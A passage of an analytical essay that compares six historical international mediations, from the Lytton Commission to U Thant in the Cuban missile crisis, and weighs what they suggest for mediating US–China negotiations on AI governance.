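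China wanted Manchuria back, but Japan's army wanted to keep it and moved much faster than the inquiry. The commission reached Tokyo on 29 February 1932. The next day, the rulers whom the Japanese army had installed in Manchuria declared an independent state called Manchukuo. Japan recognised it in September, just before the League published Lytton's report.

The report was more conciliatory than its reputation suggests. It found that Japan had not acted in self-defence and that Manchukuo did not come from a genuine independence movement. But it concluded that simply restoring the previous situation would solve nothing. It proposed a self-governing Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty, with a local police force as its only armed force and treaties to protect Japan's economic interests.

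The League's Assembly accepted the findings on 24 February 1933 by 42 votes to one, but no government imposed sanctions. Japan's delegates walked out, and a month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

Lytton, who went on to campaign for the League, blamed its member governments for the failure, not the inquiry. Christopher Thorne, in a history of the crisis, was more sympathetic to those governments, which were in the middle of the Depression, had few forces in East Asia and could not have compelled Japan without risking a war. Ian Nish paid more attention to politics in Tokyo. The army had acted without the cabinet's approval, and after naval officers murdered the prime minister in May 1932, few civilians dared to oppose the army. Nish's explanation seems the most useful here, because it suggests that Lytton's terms may have been acceptable to some Japanese leaders who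 no longer controlled the decision.

Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* predicts a similar fate for the UN's scientific panel on AI, based on the record of the UN's climate panel. The climate panel first reported in 1990, and after six rounds of assessments, yearly emissions are more than 50% higher than they were then. The essay concludes that evidence changes little unless somebody with power acts on it, and that the AI panel will almost certainly be useless.

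Research on the ozone layer helped to produce a treaty that worked. The effect of climate science is harder to judge, because the record doesn't show how high emissions would have been without it. But findings can come too late. The Lytton Commission took about nine months to report on Manchuria, by which time Japan had created a state there. A panel that reports on AI once a year could easily describe a situation that has already changed.

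### Kofi Annan and Lakhdar Brahimi in Syria

The UN estimated that the Syrian government's war on its opponents had killed more than 7,500 people by the end of February 2012. The UN and the Arab League appointed Kofi Annan, a former UN Secretary-General, as their joint envoy. His six-point plan called for a ceasefire supervised by the UN, access for aid, the release of prisoners, freedom for journalists, the right to protest and a political process led by Syrians.

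Bashar al-Assad's government accepted the plan in March, and a ceasefire began on 12 April. The Security Council sent up to 300 unarmed observers, who could see violations but had no means of stopping them. Violence fell at first, then rose again. In late May the observers counted the dead after a massacre of more than 100 people at Houla, and in mid-June they stopped patrolling because it had become too dangerous.

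Annan then tried to get the outside powers to agree. On 30 June the United States, Russia and others endorsed a plan in Geneva for a transitional government with full executive powers, formed "by mutual consent". Washington took this to mean that Assad had to go, since the opposition would never consent to him, but Moscow disagreed. On 19 July Russia and China vetoed a resolution that threatened sanctions, and on 2 August Annan announced his resignation. He blamed the fighting parties and the quarrels in the Security Council, and said that no envoy could want peace more than they did.

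His successor, the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, brought the government and the opposition to Switzerland in early 2014. The government wanted to discuss terrorism first, while the opposition wanted to discuss the transition. After two rounds they couldn't agree on an agenda for a third. Brahimi apologised to the Syrian people and left in May. He said later that the government had come only to please Russia, and that outside countries had put their own interests first.

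Raymond Hinnebusch and William Zartman, who studied both missions, stress that neither side felt trapped in a stalemate, because each still expected to win with help from abroad. Other accounts blame Russia for protecting Assad, or Western governments for insisting that he leave. Martti Ahtisaari, the mediator in Aceh, said in 2015 that Russia's UN ambassador had suggested to him early in 2012 that Assad might step aside as part of a deal. According to Ahtisaari, Western governments ignored the suggestion because they thought Assad was about to fall. Nobody has confirmed that the Russian government meant it.

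The split over Syria was part of a wider change, according to The Jakarta Post's *The new architecture of peace* (2026). Its author joined the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private Swiss foundation, about twenty years ago. Governments such as Indonesia's could use the foundation to contact armed groups they refused to meet, and could deny having done so. The essay treats 2015 as the high point of mediation, after peace agreements in Aceh, Nepal, the Philippines and South Sudan, and attributes the decline since then largely to competition among great powers. South Sudan is a doubtful example, because its agreement collapsed into fighting within a year, but the explanation fits Syria well.

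Great-power rivalry hampered Annan and Brahimi's mediation in Syria, and in talks on AI it would be the dispute itself. The two mediators could at least hope that Washington and Moscow would jointly press the Syrians, but nobody is in a position to put similar pressure on the United States and China.

### The Black Sea grain deal

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its navy cut off the Ukrainian ports that shipped much of the world's wheat, maize and sunflower oil. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had no mandate from the Security Council to negotiate the reopening of the ports, since Russia has a veto there. He personally proposed it to Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky in April, and Türkiye, which controls the passage out of the Black Sea, helped broker the terms.

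The agreement of 22 July 2022 was deliberately small and left out the war itself. Merchant ships could use three Ukrainian ports and an agreed corridor, and joint teams from Russia, Ukraine, Türkiye and the UN inspected the ships near Istanbul on the way in and out. Ukraine would not sign anything with Russia, so each signed a matching text with Türkiye and the UN. In a separate memorandum, the UN promised to help Russia export its own food and fertiliser. Rebeca Grynspan, now the leading candidate to succeed Guterres, led that work.

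Both sides got something they wanted. Ukraine earned money from its harvest. Russia hoped for easier exports, and it avoided blame for hunger in countries whose goodwill it valued. The deal survived a Russian missile strike on the port of Odesa the day after the signing and a four-day Russian walkout that autumn. In one year, ships carried almost 33 million tonnes of food.

The Black Sea grain deal needed renewing every few months, which gave Russia repeated chances to ask for more. Russia also slowed the deal through the joint inspections that every ship needed. The number of inspections per day fell by more than half, and Ukraine blamed the Russian inspectors. Russia let the agreement lapse on 17 July 2023.

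Moscow said that only Ukraine's half of the bargain had worked, and complained that the West had not reconnected Russia's agricultural bank to the SWIFT payments network. Guterres had proposed a workaround through a subsidiary of the bank, and said afterwards that taking part in such agreements was a choice. The complaint had some substance, because Western banks, insurers and governments controlled much of what Russia wanted and the UN could only ask them for it. But Russia was exporting record amounts of wheat anyway, so many Western officials and analysts concluded that it now gained more by leaving than by staying.

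Ukraine then opened its own route along the coast. Its missiles and drones had pushed the Russian navy out of the western Black Sea, and within months its exports had largely recovered. Ukraine eventually relied on force instead of the agreement, but the mediators had kept the grain moving during the year when Ukraine could not have opened a route alone.

Of the four cases, the grain deal is closest to what Washington and Beijing have tried on AI. Their incident channel is also a small arrangement, set out in separate texts, between governments that remain hostile on larger matters. The grain deal suggests that such an arrangement can survive even a war, as long as each side keeps benefiting.

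### U Thant and the Cuban missile crisis

U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, had been acting UN Secretary-General for less than a year when John F. Kennedy announced on 22 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. From 24 October, the US Navy would stop ships bound for the island. Kennedy called this a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war.

The Security Council gave Thant no mandate, but almost half of the UN's members, most of them non-aligned, asked him to step in. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) reconstructs what he did from UN archives, Soviet material and transcripts of Kennedy's meetings with his advisers.

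On 24 October Thant sent Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev the same message, asking the Soviet Union to stop shipping arms to Cuba and the United States to suspend the quarantine for two or three weeks while they talked. The Americans tried to delay the message because it did not mention the missiles already in Cuba, and Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Kennedy that the proposal was very dangerous. The Soviet ambassador scolded Thant for not condemning the quarantine. But Khrushchev accepted the proposal the next day.

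Before that answer arrived, Kennedy had thought of a use for Thant. Late on the night of the 24th, he told an official that he wanted to let the Soviets stop their ships without appearing humiliated. The State Department drafted the points for a new appeal, and the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, gave them to Thant the next morning. That afternoon, Thant presented the idea as his own and asked Khrushchev, in almost the same words, to keep Soviet ships out of the interception zone. He also asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation, and both leaders agreed.

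Khrushchev could accept this proposal from the UN but hardly from Kennedy. Supporters of mediation on AI hope for the same effect in Beijing. The method depends on secrecy, though, because Khrushchev might have suspected a trap if he had known who wrote the proposal.

Thant's appeals gave Kennedy a reason to wait and dealt with the Soviet ships that were still coming. They did not turn the fleet around, since many ships had reversed course before Khrushchev replied to Thant, as Kennedy knew. On 25 October Kennedy told Macmillan that he didn't want a fight with a Russian ship while Thant was arranging for the Russians to stay away. The next day Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, argued that extending the blockade to fuel and flying over Cuba at night with flares should wait until Thant's talks had had a chance. These remarks are unusually good evidence of a mediator's influence because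 the men made them in private while deciding what to do.

Thant also outlined a settlement in which the Soviet Union would remove the missiles and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. He raised it in the Security Council on 24 October and pressed it on Stevenson and Rusk two days later. Khrushchev proposed much the same in a letter that reached Washington that evening. Thant said he took the idea from a speech by Cuba's president. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think Khrushchev may have planted it through a Soviet official in New York. If so, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both using Thant to try out their proposals on each other.

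The United States and the Soviet Union made the final bargain without Thant. On 27 October Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. Even before he heard about the offer, Khrushchev, who by then feared an American invasion, told his colleagues that they had to retreat. If Moscow refused the secret trade, President Kennedy's fallback was to have a former UN official ask Thant to propose it publicly, so that the president could accept it from the UN.

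Thant had the least success with inspections. Washington and Moscow agreed that the UN would check the dismantling of the missile sites, but they had not consulted Fidel Castro. Thant flew to Havana on 30 October, and Castro refused to admit inspectors. Instead, the Americans photographed the sites from the air and counted the missiles on the decks of departing ships. An AI agreement could face the same problem if the United States and China promised inspections of data centres in a third country, such as Malaysia, without asking its government.

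Historians disagree about how much credit Thant deserves. The traditional account is that Kennedy's threat of force made Khrushchev back down. Stevenson told the Senate in 1963 that Thant's intervention was the indispensable first step towards a peaceful end, though the two men were friends. Richard Walton, quoted in *Crisis Control & The U.N* (1983), credited Thant with the breathing space that prevented a clash at sea. *Gambling with armageddon* (Sherwin, 2020) goes further and suggests that the crisis might not have ended peacefully without the UN. In *U Thant helped save the world from nuclear war in 1962*, Thant Myint-U (2025) adds that his grandfather's office often prevented him from claiming credit, while governments were eager to claim it.

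These explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes allow. The threat of force explains why Khrushchev wanted a way out, and Thant helped give both leaders time to agree on one.

Thant did much worse later. By the end of the 1960s, the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had badly strained his relations with Washington, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 had made the UN look ineffectual, according to The Strategist. Business Today (2026) reports his grandson's view that the Secretary-General had no real power but could step in because of the status of the office. Thant had that status in both periods, so it cannot explain why he succeeded over Cuba and failed over Vietnam. He probably succeeded over Cuba because both leaders were frightened in October 1962 and wanted to stop.

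### The Pope, Argentina and Chile

Argentina and Chile both claimed three small islands, Picton, Nueva and Lennox, at the eastern end of the Beagle Channel near Cape Horn. The islands mattered mostly for the sea around them. In 1977 a panel of international judges awarded them to Chile, and in early 1978 Argentina's military government rejected the ruling. By December Argentina was about to invade.

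Pope John Paul II offered to send an envoy, and Cardinal Antonio Samorè flew to Buenos Aires on 26 December. On 8 January 1979 the two governments formally asked the Pope to mediate. They also promised to pull their troops back and not to use force.

The Holy See has no army or economic power to enforce anything. As The Independent's *Two words that could stop Pope Leo* explains, papal mediators have instead made compromise easier. A ruler could present a concession as obedience to a moral authority rather than as weakness in front of an enemy. This helped a good deal in two mostly Catholic countries under military rule.

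In December 1980 the Pope proposed that Chile keep the islands but only a narrow strip of sea around them, with a larger area for both countries to share. Chile accepted. Argentina's generals never did, and the talks dragged on for years. Samorè died in 1983 without seeing them succeed.

Argentina's position changed after its military government fell, following defeat by Britain in the 1982 Falklands war. The new elected president, Raúl Alfonsín, wanted to settle the dispute with Chile. In November 1984 about 82% of Argentine voters backed the terms in a referendum, and the two countries signed a treaty at the Vatican four days later. Chile got the islands and Argentina got most of the disputed sea.

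One explanation for the treaty is the Pope's authority and Samorè's patience, and another is the fall of the generals. The generals' refusal in 1981 shows that papal authority alone was not enough. But without the truce of January 1979, war might well have broken out before Alfonsín came to power. The mediator's main achievement was to keep the peace for almost six years, until a government that wanted a deal took over.

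A mediator on AI could not count on that much time. The islands did not change between 1978 and 1984, but after six years of talks on AI, two countries would be discussing a different technology. No religious leader has that kind of authority in both Washington and Beijing, either.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Did both parties want a deal? | Were the major powers united? | Was the task narrow? | Could others see compliance? | Did the mediator have leverage? |
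|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1915–16 | No, both sides hoped to win | No, they were at war | No | Mostly, had there been a deal | Yes, a great deal |
| Lytton, 1931–33 | China did, Japan's army did not | In words only | The inquiry was, the settlement was not | Yes | No |
| Annan and Brahimi, 2012–14 | No | No | No | Partly, through observers | Very little |
| Grain deal, 2022–23 | Yes, for a year | No, but they tolerated the deal | Yes | Yes, through joint inspections | Some |
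| U Thant, 1962 | Yes | They were the parties | Yes at first | Yes, from the air and at sea | No |
| The Pope, 1979–84 | Chile did, Argentina only later | Yes, none stood in the way | Yes | Yes | Only moral authority |

The factor that best matches the results is whether both parties wanted a deal. Mediation failed where one party still expected to win, and the grain deal ended when Russia stopped wanting it. But this reasoning is partly circular, because often the best evidence that a government wanted a deal is that it made one. What a government wants can also change easily, as it did in Argentina, and a historian writing in 1981 would have counted the papal mediation as a failure.

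The narrowness of the task is a more useful explanation because a mediator can influence it. House and the envoys to Syria tried to settle whole wars, while Guterres dealt only with three ports. Thant first asked for a pause of two or three weeks in the arms shipments and the quarantine, and the two sides negotiated over the missiles afterwards. For AI, this favours narrow questions, such as how to report a runaway agent, over broad ones, such as who may build superintelligence.

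In all three cases where the parties reached a deal, each could tell fairly easily whether the other was keeping it. Being able to see compliance was not enough to produce agreement, though. Anybody could see Japanese troops in Manchuria, and the observers in Syria watched a ceasefire fail. None of the six cases involved a promise that was easy to break in secret, so they provide little evidence about whether a mediator could get rivals to accept a limit on training AI models.

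Leverage helped less than one might expect. House had the most and achieved nothing, while Thant and the Pope succeeded without any material leverage. But the weaker mediators may have had easier cases, so this doesn't show that leverage is useless or harmful.

The unity of the major powers is the hardest factor to apply. It mattered in Syria, where outside powers were arming and protecting the two sides. In 1962 the two strongest powers were themselves the parties, as they would be in talks on AI. Jeffrey Feltman, the former head of political affairs at the UN, told Goldberg that the UN had contributed to peace and security even during the Cold War, when the Council was also paralysed. Thant's mediation supports this, although it concerned a danger that both leaders could see coming within days.

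Six cases can't prove much about which factors matter. A factor unrelated to success, with answers as random as coin tosses, would still match all six outcomes once in 64 tries. With five such factors, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 8%. If two of the six answers for each factor are open to argument, and a writer settles them to fit the outcome, the chance rises to about 28%. Several answers in the table are debatable, and so is whether the grain deal counts as a failure.

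The cases are also famous, and mediations become famous by ending in disaster or preventing one. They therefore leave out quiet successes and the many offers of help that governments privately declined. Even the best-documented case doesn't settle whether mediation changed the outcome. Kennedy let a Soviet tanker, the Bucharest, through the blockade on 25 October, and he might have kept finding reasons to wait even if Thant had never written to him.
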